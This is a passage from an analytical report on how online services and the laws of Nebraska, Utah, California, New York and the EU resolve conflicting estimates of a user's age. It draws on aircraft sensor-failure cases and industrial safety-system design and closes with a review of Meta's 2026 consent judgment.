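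The crew then slowed down to check that the protections worked. Airbus's manual requires at least 10,000 feet for this check, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but the crew improvised it and were at about 3,000 feet when the aircraft stalled. As the speed fell, the true angle rose while the two stuck readings stayed low, so the protections never activated, and the crew kept slowing down as they waited for them. Sensor 3 still worked and set off the stall warning. The captain reacted correctly at first, but the crew lost control, and the recordings end 62 seconds after the warning began.

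Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), by the former Boeing avionics supervisor Peter Lemme, describes this as two bad sensors outvoting a good one, but the actual rule was probably a little different. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's accident investigator, explains the rule for the closely related A321. The flight computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject any that is too far from it. If they reject neither sensor 1 nor sensor 2, they calculate the angle from those two alone.

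If the true angle were 16 degrees, for example, the readings would be 4.2, 3.8 and 16, with an average of 8. The computers would reject the correct reading first because it would be the furthest from the average. The BEA findings that Albright reproduces attribute the loss of the protections to the two blocked sensors and don't mention a rejection of sensor 3. Under the rule that the BFU describes, such a rejection would not have affected the protections, because the computers would have ignored sensor 3 either way.

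Comparing two calculations of the aircraft's weight did reveal the fault. The computers based one on the angle of attack and the other on the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. The results differed enough to produce a "CHECK GW" message, which the crew didn't notice. The second calculation could expose the frozen angle-of-attack sensors because it didn't depend on them. When a system estimates a user's age, a parent linking to the account as a teenager's provides similarly independent evidence, unlike a second model trained on the same posts as the first.

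The BFU was investigating a November 2014 incident on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, with 109 people aboard. Sensors 1 and 2 again stuck at similar values, 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The protection activates at a lower angle as an aircraft flies faster, and when that angle dropped below the stuck readings, the computers pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute into the descent, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only correct one.

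The captain stopped the descent by pulling the stick all the way back, and the crew then had to keep pulling to stay level. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed sensor 3's data, but doing so changed nothing. They later worked out that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which disabled the protection. The aircraft landed safely.

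Two sensors stuck in agreement thus disabled a protection the first aircraft needed and triggered an unnecessary one on the second. Regulators responded in 2014 by requiring an emergency procedure that told crews how to switch the protection off. A rule on the website of the US Department of Transportation also requires flight-computer software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

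### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its flight-control function MCAS used only one of them at a time. MCAS pushed the nose down when that sensor's reading was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor's reading was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly and the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

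Boeing had intended to alert the pilots when the two sensors disagreed. On the earlier 737-800, the alert appears when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. On most MAX aircraft the alert didn't work, because the software enabled it only on planes with an optional cockpit gauge that most airlines hadn't bought. A working alert wouldn't have stopped MCAS by itself, but it would have warned the crew that one of the sensors was wrong.

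Two sensors can show that something is wrong but not which of them is right. Satcom Guru explains that designers can then disable whatever function depends on the sensors, and that doing nothing is safer than acting on bad data. Boeing proposed changing MCAS to compare both sensors and shut off when they disagree. The change wouldn't help if both sensors failed together, as on flight 888T.

When two age estimates differ, an online service would first have to decide which function to disable. If it left the account unchanged, it would still be showing personalised ads to a possible child. Ad personalisation is the function acting on uncertain data, so it is the one to switch off. If the service is considering deleting the account, the same reasoning favours holding off.

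MCAS was also a safeguard, meant to help pilots avoid a stall. One wrong estimate was enough to activate it, and the pilots had trouble overriding it. An age safeguard is far less dangerous, but if a single estimate can trigger it, the user needs a way to reverse it.

Lemme's preferred remedy is to make each sensor easier to check on its own. The Lion Air sensor had a large constant error that a simple test could have detected before takeoff, and the Ethiopian sensor's reading changed implausibly fast. Companies can run similar checks on age models. For instance, if a model's score for an account stays the same for a year while the user posts every day, the model may no longer be receiving the posts.

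### Keeping control and protection apart

Refineries and chemical plants have one system that runs production and a safety system that shuts it down in an emergency. IEC 61511, the safety standard for these industries, requires the production system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system. A company may combine the two, but then everything that could interfere with the safety function must also meet the safety requirements.

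In a tank that must not overflow, a controller reads the level and opens the inlet valve when the level is low. If its sensor sticks at "low", the controller keeps filling the tank. An emergency cut-off that relies on the same sensor will also receive "low" and do nothing, so one fault both creates the danger and disables the protection. Designers therefore normally give the cut-off its own sensor, logic and valve. This separation also prevents operators from changing the level at which the cut-off acts when they adjust the controller to raise output.

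An advertising model corresponds to the controller, and a safety classifier corresponds to the cut-off. To be separate, the classifier would need its own training labels and threshold, which staff with revenue targets couldn't change. Its decisions would also have to take effect directly, just as a plant's cut-off closes a valve whether or not the controller has detected a problem. For example, the classifier could send the ad server an instruction to stop personalising ads for an account, without revealing the user's age to the advertising model. This would comply with Google's ban on using the Android age signal for advertising while still protecting the child from personalised ads.

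By contrast, TikTok's age classes triggered no automatic restrictions, according to a former employee, so they were like a level sensor with no valve attached. YouTube's label for children's videos does trigger restrictions, but YouTube usually lets creators, who earn more without the label, overrule its own model, much like a plant that lets the production team overrule the cut-off.

Complete separation would waste good evidence, since the advertising model may have evidence that the safety classifier lacks. A one-way rule keeps most of that evidence by letting the advertising model add protection but never remove it. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, the protective component flagged 70 of 100 minors and 60 of 900 adults. If the two components' errors are independent, also acting on the advertising component's flags would protect about 6 more minors and restrict about 8 more adults.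 A company that considers a missed minor nine times as bad as a false alarm should accept that trade.

Formal separation doesn't guarantee independent errors, as the 27 programs showed. Two teams with different managers may still train their models on the same birthday posts.

### Where the comparison fails

A plant usually has a known safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. A red signal delays passengers but doesn't endanger them. An aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state, which is why the unnecessary protection over Spain was so dangerous. For an online service, whether there is a safe state depends on the action. Switching off personalised ads is close to a red signal, but restricting a person always takes something away from them, and closing their account can take away a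 great deal.

Disagreement is also stronger evidence of a fault in a plant than in an AI system. Two working pressure sensors on the same tank should give nearly the same reading, so a large gap shows that at least one is faulty. Two age models can give 60% and 20% probabilities that a user is a minor and both be calibrated, because they have different evidence. Rejecting the outlier, as the Airbus computers do, would therefore be a mistake. If two models receive only adult browsing data and a third receives a message in which the user mentions being in eighth grade, the third model's estimate will be the outlier and probably the best of the three. Voting also discards the strength of each piece of evidence, which the methods for combining probabilities keep.

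Plants also get their failure rates from tests that show whether a sensor works, and technicians then repair or replace any that don't. But an age model can work as designed and still miss 20% of minors, and no repair will bring that rate to zero.

The formula λT/2 still has a rough counterpart, because models get worse as teenagers change how they write and what they watch. Suppose a model misses 20% of minors when new and one percentage point more each month, until an audit leads the company to retrain it. It will miss an average of 26% with yearly audits and 20.5% with monthly audits.

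Finally, age detectors differ from tank pressure sensors because some teenagers try to look older. Once one of them finds a way past a detector, others can copy it. Having an older sibling use the account for a week, for example, may get a teenager past the browsing model, the chat model and the selfie check together. Detectors that failed independently when the company tested them can later acquire a common cause of failure, so the company has to keep measuring how often they fail together.

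## Which estimate does the law make binding?

Nebraska, Utah, California and New York now have rules for what a company must do when its evidence about a user's age conflicts, and these rules can produce different results for the same account. Nebraska's rule is in force, New York's and California's start in January 2027, and Utah's starts in May 2027.

### Four conflict rules

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025) protects users whom an online service "knows" to be under 18. The bill defines this knowledge as "all information and inferences known" to the service about a user's age, including any age it has attributed to the user "for any purpose", such as marketing. A company whose advertising system classifies a user as 17 therefore can't claim that it didn't know the user was under 18. If that classification is inconsistent with the age the user gave, the service "shall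 disregard self-identified age".

The service must give known minors the strictest privacy settings by default and may not show them targeted advertising. It also may not profile them unless a feature they asked for needs it. So if an advertising model labels someone 17, the profiling rule largely stops the company from running that model on them.

The act took effect in January 2026, and since July the state has been able to seek penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. At first it covered only the few companies that made at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. According to LexBlog, an amendment greatly widened its reach on 17 July 2026. It now covers companies that make most of their revenue online and either take in more than $25 million a year or process the data of at least 50,000 people, households or devices. The amendment, in the Nebraska Legislature's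 *Legislative Bill 838* (2026), kept the definition of knowledge word for word.

That definition has a gap because Google's "unknown" advertising group is not an age, so putting someone in it doesn't contradict anything they have said. A company that sells access to an unlabelled, mostly teenage audience may never trigger the conflict rule.

In Utah, the most protective age estimate is binding. Under the Utah Legislature's *Developer requirements* (2026), an app developer must use the "lowest age category" indicated by the app store's age verification or by "age data independently collected by the developer". The rule applies only when the developer first sets up its own safety features or defaults, so it has no effect on a developer without safety features. Parents can change a child's settings afterwards.

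A trade association sued over the Utah law but dropped the suit in April 2026, after the state removed its attorney general's power to enforce the law. *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that parents of a harmed child can still sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Developers have a defence if they relied in good faith on the app store's data and otherwise met their obligations. A developer that ignored its own evidence of a lower age would probably lose this defence, because using the lowest category is one of those obligations.

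A 2025 California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), makes the age signal from a user's device the "primary indicator" of the user's age. The signal comes from a birthdate or age that someone enters when setting up the device, and nobody has to verify it. If the developer has "internal clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong, the developer must use that information instead.

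The first version deemed a developer to have actual knowledge of the age in the signal, but didn't make clear whether this still applied once the developer had better information. The Motion Picture Association, whose members run streaming services with shared family accounts, complained. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), the association wanted such services to be able to rely on their own data, but the bill's author chose to clarify the rule for everyone.

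Under the amendment, signed in September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), a developer with clear and convincing information about a user's age, such as a parent's statement about a child's subaccount, has actual knowledge of that age. The amendment protects developers from liability for a wrong signal if they make a good-faith effort to comply. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, so wrongly restricting adults does not increase them. The digital rights group EFF argued before the amendment passed that the underlying law is unconstitutional.

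New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires a further check, and the state released the final rules in July 2026. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a social media platform may not show a New York user a personalised feed until an approved method has found the user to be an adult or a parent has consented. Approved methods can include inferring age from activity on the platform, but an accredited outside tester must certify each method every year.

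The rules cap how often a method may mistake minors for adults, at 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and 15% for 17-year-olds. If 1,000 people aged 17 take a check that only just meets the standard, 150 of them will pass as adults. Capping one type of error in this way is the Neyman–Pearson approach. The cap is looser for 17-year-olds because they are harder to tell from adults and a mistake about them usually matters less.

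When an age check gives no clear answer, according to PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act*, a platform may presume that the user is an adult only if the user has completed all the required methods, at least one of them meets a minimum standard of total accuracy, and the platform has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor. Users wrongly classified as minors can appeal, and a platform can't shut minors out altogether. At worst, the law leaves a misclassified adult with a feed that isn't personalised and no night-time notifications about it.

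The New York rules may not start on time. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* that the tech trade group NetChoice has sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports that the group wants a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect on 25 January 2027.

### One account under four laws

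Suppose a user says they are 21, the advertising model classifies them as 17, and their device or app store sends a signal that they are an adult. In the table, each law is assumed to be in force and to apply to the company.

| State | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Minor | The advertising class counts as knowledge and displaces the stated age |
| Utah | Minor if the advertising class is "collected" data, otherwise adult | The lowest category governs when safety features are first set |
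| California | Probably adult | The signal governs unless the advertising class is clear and convincing |
| New York | No personalised feed without an age check or a parent's consent | A stated age doesn't establish adulthood, and neither does a signal from an uncertified method |

Nebraska's result isn't certain, because the act doesn't say how to weigh the evidence that remains once the service has disregarded the stated age. The adult signal is also "information" about the user's age. But if it comes from a birthday that the user typed into a phone, the service should arguably disregard it as a second self-identified age. An ID check by the app store would be much stronger evidence, and a court might hesitate to let a guess made for advertising outweigh it.

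In New York, the age label a platform uses for advertising matters if the age check is inconclusive, because the platform can't presume a user is an adult if it knows they are a minor. The September 2025 draft rules counted a minor's own declaration and the result of an age check as knowledge, according to Mondaq's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe*. It is less clear whether an uncertified advertising label would count.

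None of the laws specifies a probability. An advertising model that gives this user a 20% chance of being a minor may have "attributed" no age, or it may have attributed adulthood. Whoever sets the threshold for the advertising label therefore partly decides what the company counts as knowing under Nebraska law. If the advertising team raises its threshold for a teenage label from 50% to 80%, an account scored at 60% loses the label that contradicted its stated age, although the evidence is the same. The 60% score may still count as an "inference", but a prosecutor would have to argue about what the score means instead of pointing to a label.

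California's "clear and convincing" sounds like a probability because courts use the phrase for a standard of proof between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported asking his colleagues on a New York federal court to express that standard as a probability. Those who did gave figures from 60% to 75%. The protective model's 60% for the example account would only just meet the lowest figure.

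The California standard also applies in both directions, which creates two thresholds that no single comparison of the two errors can justify. Suppose the bar is 75%. If the device signal is "adult", the developer protects the user only when its own information indicates at least a 75% chance that the user is a minor. That threshold is right if missing a minor is a third as bad as a false alarm. If the signal is "child", the developer removes protection only when there is at least a 75% chance that the user is an adult, which is right if missing a minor is three times as bad as a false alarm.

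One could defend the rule by assuming that the two errors are equally bad and that an adult signal divides the odds that the user is a minor by three. A developer whose own information gives a 75% chance of a minor (odds of 3 to 1) would then be at 50% after taking the signal into account. But the signal is the same whether a parent or a fourteen-year-old entered the birthday, and the two entries are not equally good evidence. Few people who write laws to protect children would accept that the two errors are equally bad.

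The California law makes it harder to settle the conflict by asking the user, because companies may not "prompt the user to change the user's age information". The ban is presumably meant to stop apps from coaching children to claim they are adults. It could also discourage a developer from asking for proof of age when its own evidence contradicts the signal, although asking for proof isn't necessarily prompting the user to change anything.

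### When the user is telling the truth

Suppose a user truthfully states an age of 16, but the advertising model estimates their age as 21. The estimate is inconsistent with the stated age, so under Nebraska's wording the service must disregard the stated age. If the service has no other evidence of age, only the estimate remains. The service then doesn't know that the user is a minor, and the act's protections don't apply.

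This could happen often. If a company sorted all its users into age bands that start at 18, as Google's do, it would contradict every minor's stated age.

A court would have good reasons to reject this reading. The sentence is evidently meant to stop a company from selling a user to advertisers as a teenager while treating them as an adult everywhere else. The act requires the service to disregard the stated age but doesn't require it to accept the advertising class, and any other evidence, such as posts about school, still counts as knowledge. A company that relied on the literal wording would also risk $50,000 per violation on a reading that defeats the act's purpose.

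The Nebraska act also provides that when it conflicts with other laws, the law giving minors the greatest protection controls. This clause resolves conflicts between laws, so it doesn't settle which estimate governs. It would help a 12-year-old who truthfully states that age, because COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, would still apply, but it doesn't help a 16-year-old, who is too old for COPPA. The legislature could fix the problem by telling services to disregard the stated age only when the advertising class is younger, but it re-enacted the sentence unchanged in 2026.

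In California, the result depends on the age bracket the device signals. If the device correctly signals that the user is 16 or 17, that bracket governs unless the advertising model's estimate of 21 is clear and convincing. An ordinary advertising guess shouldn't meet that standard. But the law has no exception for information that points to an adult, so a developer with a very confident model would have to stop protecting the user as a minor, even if the model was wrong.

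The more worrying case in California is a teenager using a parent's old phone. The device sends an adult signal, the teenager tells the app they are 16, and the advertising model also classifies them as an adult. The developer must follow the adult signal unless the teenager's statement counts as clear and convincing information about their age. The law's examples of such information all come from the account holder, who must be an adult, but the list isn't exhaustive. The statement is good evidence, since teenagers who lie about their age usually claim to be older. A developer would have a strong argument for treating it as decisive, but one that ignored it might still claim to have followed the signal in good faith.

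Utah's rule works well here because a birthday the user enters is plainly age data the developer has collected. The lowest age category is therefore the one that includes 16, and the user gets the teenager's defaults. In New York, the user gets no personalised feed unless a parent consents or an approved method determines that they are an adult, and the advertising model's estimate doesn't count unless a tester has certified the model.

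### Is a predicted age "collected"?

For the user who states 21, Utah's answer depends on the meaning of "collected", which the developer requirements don't define. A developer collects a birthday, but it produces the age that a model predicts from viewing history. Nebraska's act refers to "inferences", which suggests that a legislature can include predictions explicitly when it wants to.

The argument for including predictions is that the phrase covers "age data", not just verified ages, so even a made-up birthday counts. It would be strange to count a false birthday but not a well-tested prediction. In 2022, California's attorney general faced a similar question under the state's consumer privacy law, which lets people see the personal information that a business has "collected" about them. He concluded that this includes inferences the business has generated itself. A Utah court could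 ignore that opinion because it concerns a different law in another state, but it shows that the broader reading is plausible.

Whether predictions count under Utah's rule can affect many people. Suppose an app store lists all 1,000 accounts in the earlier example as adults, although 100 belong to minors. If predictions count, the rule gives a minor's defaults to everyone flagged by either the protective or the advertising component, which is about 76 minors and 68 adults if the components' errors are independent. If predictions don't count, nobody gets those defaults.

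The question may matter less because of when the rule applies. A developer usually sets its defaults when someone first opens the app, before a behavioural model has any data on that person. Predictions matter more when a developer adds a safety feature for existing users, whose behaviour it may have recorded for years.

Reading "collected" broadly would also expose developers to lawsuits over noisy models. A developer that roughly labeled users as teenagers for advertising would have to use that label when setting safety defaults or risk paying $1,000 per violation. Some developers would improve the label, and others would delete it.

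### When does a company know something?

Nebraska's act defines knowledge, but many laws leave the definition to regulators and courts. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), COPPA covers services directed to children and other services with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. A general-audience service doesn't have to investigate its users' ages.

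The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, if the information is relevant to their duties. The company usually can't avoid this by showing that the wrong department had the information. In 2019 the FTC accused Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, of having actual knowledge of children on its service, partly because parents had complained. In two weeks of September 2016, more than 300 parents had asked the company to close a child's account. Musical.ly settled, so no court ruled on the argument, but the FTC evidently thought that messages to customer support were enough to give the company actual knowledge.

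A model's estimate is a harder case because employees may never see it. An advertising system can classify an account as a 12-year-old's, choose an advertisement and discard the estimate within a second. The law doesn't automatically attribute software's output to the company as knowledge, as it can with what an employee knows.

Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) on trades in which two programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The case depended partly on whether one side knew the other had made a mistake. For programs that always give the same output for the same input, the court looked at what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the trade. If an American court took the same approach to an age model, the engineers would know that the model labels thousands of users as children, but not which ones. COPPA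 would then have little force against a company that never looked at individual labels. Nebraska avoids this problem by counting the service's "inferences" as knowledge, and California by treating a developer that receives a signal as knowing the age it indicates.

Some laws use a looser test. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC seek penalties from companies that break its rules with actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", that their conduct was illegal. The version of the Kids Online Safety Act that the US Senate passed in 2024, which did not become law that year, would have applied the same phrase to knowledge that a user is a minor. The test is whether a reasonable company with the same facts would have realised the user was a minor. Those facts would include the user's posts and contacts, and an advertising label of 17 even if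 nobody had read it. The objection is that companies can't predict what a court will find reasonable, so cautious ones would check everyone's age.

The doctrine of wilful blindness treats someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

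Leaving the under-13 option off a survey, as Meta's employees discussed doing, looks like a deliberate step. The other requirement is harder to prove for any one user. If 10% of a million accounts belong to minors, the company can be virtually certain that some of its users are minors but has no reason to think that a particular user probably is. The 60% estimate for the example account might be a "high probability", although the court gave no figure, but a base rate of 10% surely isn't. The doctrine therefore works better against a company that ignores suspicious accounts than against one that never estimates anyone's age.

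### Adding up what departments know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough, but several together do. The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer took more than $10,000 in cash from one branch by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but didn't report these. A jury convicted it, and the judge fined it $1.24 million.

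To convict, the jury had to find that the bank knew about its duty to report. The judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and that a company shouldn't escape responsibility just because no single employee understood the whole operation.

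For age, the doctrine would stop a company from arguing that only its advertising team had the age label and only its safety team had the duty to act. In the TikTok case, the company's analysts had age classes for millions of users and its moderators had rules about underage accounts. Under the doctrine, the company would arguably have known which accounts the rules applied to.

Critics object that the doctrine lets courts convict a company of knowing something that nobody knew. Each employee may have acted reasonably on the information they had, and failing to put that information together is usually carelessness, which the law punishes less severely than knowing wrongdoing. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Hagemann and Grinstein argue that courts have misread the bank case, which they say doesn't support adding up innocent fragments of knowledge because the bank's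 employees had shown signs of deliberately avoiding the truth. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims, because it thought this would punish companies on a loose idea of what they ought to have known.

The critics' objection is stronger for people than for databases. Bank tellers can't easily combine what they each remember, but a company can match an advertising label to a stated birthday with a single query. If it runs such queries to measure its audience, it can hardly say that running one for child protection is impractical. But there can be good reasons to keep data apart. Nebraska, Utah and New York limit the use of age-check data for other purposes. These limits keep that data out of the advertising system,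 but they don't prevent the safety team from receiving the advertising system's estimate.

Adding up estimates also works differently from adding up facts. If the two models' evidence for the example account is independent, combining 60% and 20% gives a 77% chance of a minor, even before counting any device signal. That exceeds the highest figure that Weinstein's colleagues gave for "clear and convincing", although neither model's estimate does so alone. California's law forbids developers to wilfully disregard clear and convincing information that is "otherwise available" to them. A prosecutor could argue that the 77% was available because the company had everything it needed to calculate it. The developer could reply that nobody had done the calculation, and that the answer would have been only 60% if the models relied on the same evidence. This reply is stronger if the developer has never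 tested how the two models' errors are related, even though the law is meant to discourage ignorance.

### Reasonable certainty in Europe

Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The ban has applied to all but the smallest companies since February 2024. The article doesn't define reasonable certainty or rank sources of age information.

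A user who truthfully states an age of 16 should normally meet the test, since few adults claim to be 16 and an advertising model's contrary guess is a weak reason to doubt it. The account that states 21 is harder, because the platform could say that an advertising class of 17 is only a guess, which the user and the device contradict. A regulator could answer that the platform was certain enough of that guess to choose advertisements based on it. This answer is only partly convincing, because a guess that is right 60% of the time can be worth money to an advertiser even if it doesn't make anyone reasonably certain of the user's age.

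The standard is hard to justify by the harms of the two errors alone. An adult whom the platform mistakes for a minor loses only personalised advertising, and many adults wouldn't mind. If "reasonable certainty" means 80%, the law treats profiling a minor as a quarter as bad as showing an adult less relevant advertisements. A separate part of Article 28 softens the effect of this standard by requiring platforms that minors can use to take proportionate measures for their safety and privacy, whether or not the platform has identified a particular user as a minor.

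The better argument for a high standard is privacy, since a lower one might push platforms to collect more data about everyone's age. Under Article 28, however, platforms don't have to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. Using an estimate that an advertising model has already produced requires no additional data, so a platform has little basis for citing this provision to ignore that estimate.

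## How do platforms and AI assistants now settle conflicts over age?

On Instagram, YouTube and ChatGPT, a model's age estimate can now override an adult birth date the user entered. The services differ in what they do when the model is unsure and in whether anyone outside the company tests it.

Meta's rules are the most detailed, because a court order sets many of them out. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 48 states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young people. The settlement is a consent judgment, meaning a court entered the agreed terms as its own order. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Oakland signed it on 26 August, that it took effect the next day, and that Meta denies the allegations. The main age rules have deadlines in 2027 and 2028, so there are no results yet.

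The judgment also makes a wrong age estimate more harmful. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists what users under 18 will get by default, including a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. If Meta mistook a night-shift nurse for a sixteen-year-old, she would lose the apps during her break, a much worse result than an unwanted bedtime reminder.

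### Meta's order of evidence

The judgment defines a "Teen User" as anyone whose predicted or stated age is 13 to 17. Either source is enough, so the more protective estimate governs for those ages. This rule protects the truthful sixteen-year-old better than Nebraska's statute does, because an advertising model's estimate of 21 can't override the age the user gave.

The other rules depend on what Meta knows about the account.

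| What Meta has | How it must treat the user |
|---|---|
| A stated adult age and no assessment, in the first 14 days | Limits on contact from suspicious adults, and more age-appropriate recommendations |
| The same, after 14 days | As a teenager, but probably with only those two protections |
| An assessment that the user is 13 to 17 | As a teenager, unless the user appeals successfully |
| An earlier adult assessment, but behaviour that suggests a teenager | A further check, and as a teenager if the user declines it |
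| A suspected under-13 account with no evidence of age | As under 13, unless there is reliable evidence that someone reported it maliciously |

Published reports differ on the second row. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, reads the judgment as requiring Meta to treat new users as teenagers if they decline an age check, even if they say they are adults. AFP's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* (2026) likewise reports that any account not verified within 14 days will get a teenager's restrictions. But PPC Land reports that users who state an adult age keep only the two protections they already had. PPC Land's reading better fits the clause that EFF quotes, which goes on to make an exception that depends on the user's stated age.

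If it is right, the judgment sensibly matches the action to the evidence. When Meta knows only that a user claims to be 21, the user gets two protections that most adults would hardly notice. The time limit and the night block apply only once there is some evidence that the user is a teenager. But a fifteen-year-old who claims to be 21 also escapes the main limits until Meta assesses the account. This shouldn't last long for most users, because Meta must apply at least one age assurance method to everyone in the participating states within a year, and some methods, such as analysing activity, don't need the user's cooperation.

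Under the rule in the fourth row, an adult result isn't final. Suppose 1,000 teenagers take a check and 100 pass as adults. If Meta's monitoring later flags half of those 100, and a second check also passes one teenager in ten, 45 of the 50 are caught and 55 are still treated as adults. This assumes that teenagers who passed the first check are no more likely than others to pass the second. But a teenager with an adult-looking face who passed one selfie check will probably pass another, so Meta would do better to use a different kind of evidence the second time.

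The presumption for suspected children under 13 reverses the practice the states had complained about. According to PPC Land, when an account enters the enforcement process, Meta must check the user's posts, comments and other actions for reliable signs of age, and if it finds none, it must presume the user is under 13. Under the policy the US government attributed to TikTok, by contrast, an account with nothing on it would normally have stayed up because its owner had never admitted to being a child.

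Plenty of adults never post, so a blank account isn't by itself evidence of childhood. The case for the presumption depends on whatever brought the account to Meta's attention, such as a report from another user or a link to a known child's account. The judgment's exception covers malicious reports but not honest mistakes, which may be more common. Meta could check a sample of reports to measure what share are correct.

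Meta has also agreed to incorporate "reliable" age signals from Apple's and Google's operating systems and app stores. It is less clear what Meta must do when such a signal contradicts its own estimate, since Meta could take the signal into account without following it. Reliability matters because a signal based on an unverified birthday may only repeat a false age the user entered.

Only a supervising parent can loosen a teenager's limits, but AFP reports that the agreement has no way to verify the supervising adult's identity. When the judge asked what would stop an older sibling from posing as a guardian, Nicklas Akers, a lawyer for California, answered that there was "some fluidity, very intentionally", and that nobody planned to require a birth certificate or identification. Requiring documents would have shut out some real parents. But without them, a teenager could lose most of the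 protection even if Meta has their age right, because someone posing as a parent could loosen the limits.

### How many teenagers may Meta miss?

The judgment caps Meta's "U18 False Positive Rate", which PPC Land explains is the share of 13-to-17-year-olds whom Meta wrongly classifies as 18 or older. The caps depend on whether Meta licenses a commercially available method from another company or builds its own.

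| Method | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 3% | 10% | August 2027 |
| Meta's own | 7% | 14% | August 2027 |
| Meta's own | 5% | 10% | August 2028 |

These figures are ceilings and don't measure how well Meta's models work today. According to Meta's internal data, New Mexico had 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 and 1,030,640 adult users in March 2024. In a state with that many users, if the teenagers were split evenly between the two age bands, one of Meta's own methods that only just met the 2028 caps would misclassify about 14,700 of them as adults.

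PPC Land reports no matching cap on misclassifying adults as minors, so a method that classified everyone as a teenager would meet every target in the table. Meta won't do that, because it earns money from adults' time on its apps, which the two-hour limit would reduce. The judgment sets numerical limits on misclassifying minors as adults, the error Meta has a financial reason to tolerate. It mostly relies on Meta's self-interest and an appeal process for adults to limit the opposite error.

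Self-interest is a weaker safeguard for people who have just turned 18, because they are the hardest adults to tell apart from minors. Suppose a face scan is wrong by a year and a half on average, with errors that follow a bell curve. If Meta accepted everyone whose estimated age was at least 18, about 30% of 16- and 17-year-olds would pass. To reduce that to 10%, Meta would have to require an estimated age of about 19 and a half. It would then turn away around 70% of 18-year-olds and half of 19-year-olds, who would have to show an ID or accept a teenager's limits. The caps don't require a more accurate method, which would reduce both errors.

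The caps could also be easier to meet than they look, depending on which teenagers the testers count. Suppose that out of 1,000 seventeen-year-olds, 850 give their real age and 150 claim to be adults. If Meta's model misses 90 of those 150, it fails to detect 60% of them but misclassifies only 9% of all the seventeen-year-olds, which is under the 10% cap. Testers could avoid this problem by hiding stated ages from the model, or by reporting a separate rate for teenagers who claim to be adults, which is the rate that matters when a stated age and a predicted age conflict.

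Repeated attempts create a similar gap between test results and real use. Where users can choose a method, such as a face scan, the judgment allows each user three completed attempts per method in 24 hours, four in a month and six in two years. If a sixteen-year-old has a 10% chance of passing as an adult each time and the attempts are independent, they have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 47% chance in six. The real figures should be lower because the same face tends to get similar results, though a teenager can change the lighting or put on make-up. Since the limits apply to each method separately, a second method gives a determined teenager more chances.

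Meta must count the attempts across all the accounts that appear to belong to one person. According to PPC Land, Meta's "soft-matching" models use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to find accounts that a user hasn't linked. Without this matching, a teenager could get six more attempts by opening another account.

The judgment gives Meta a year to build and begin testing a prototype model that detects children under 13. Meta must then set a target for how many of their accounts it will find and remove in the second year. It must run the model on all accounts within two years. If it misses the target, it must explain why in writing and describe how it will change the model.

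A target number of removals is a poor measure of accuracy. The number removed doesn't show how many children's accounts remain, and it can rise because the model mistakenly removes more teenagers. An independent check on a random sample of accounts, including ones that Meta didn't remove, would show both errors, though confirming the age of an eleven-year-old without an ID is difficult.

### The tester and the auditor

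An accredited testing company must test each of Meta's age assurance methods every year, which is closer to checking one component in isolation. An independent auditor will oversee how Meta carries out the judgment and will look at the system as a whole.

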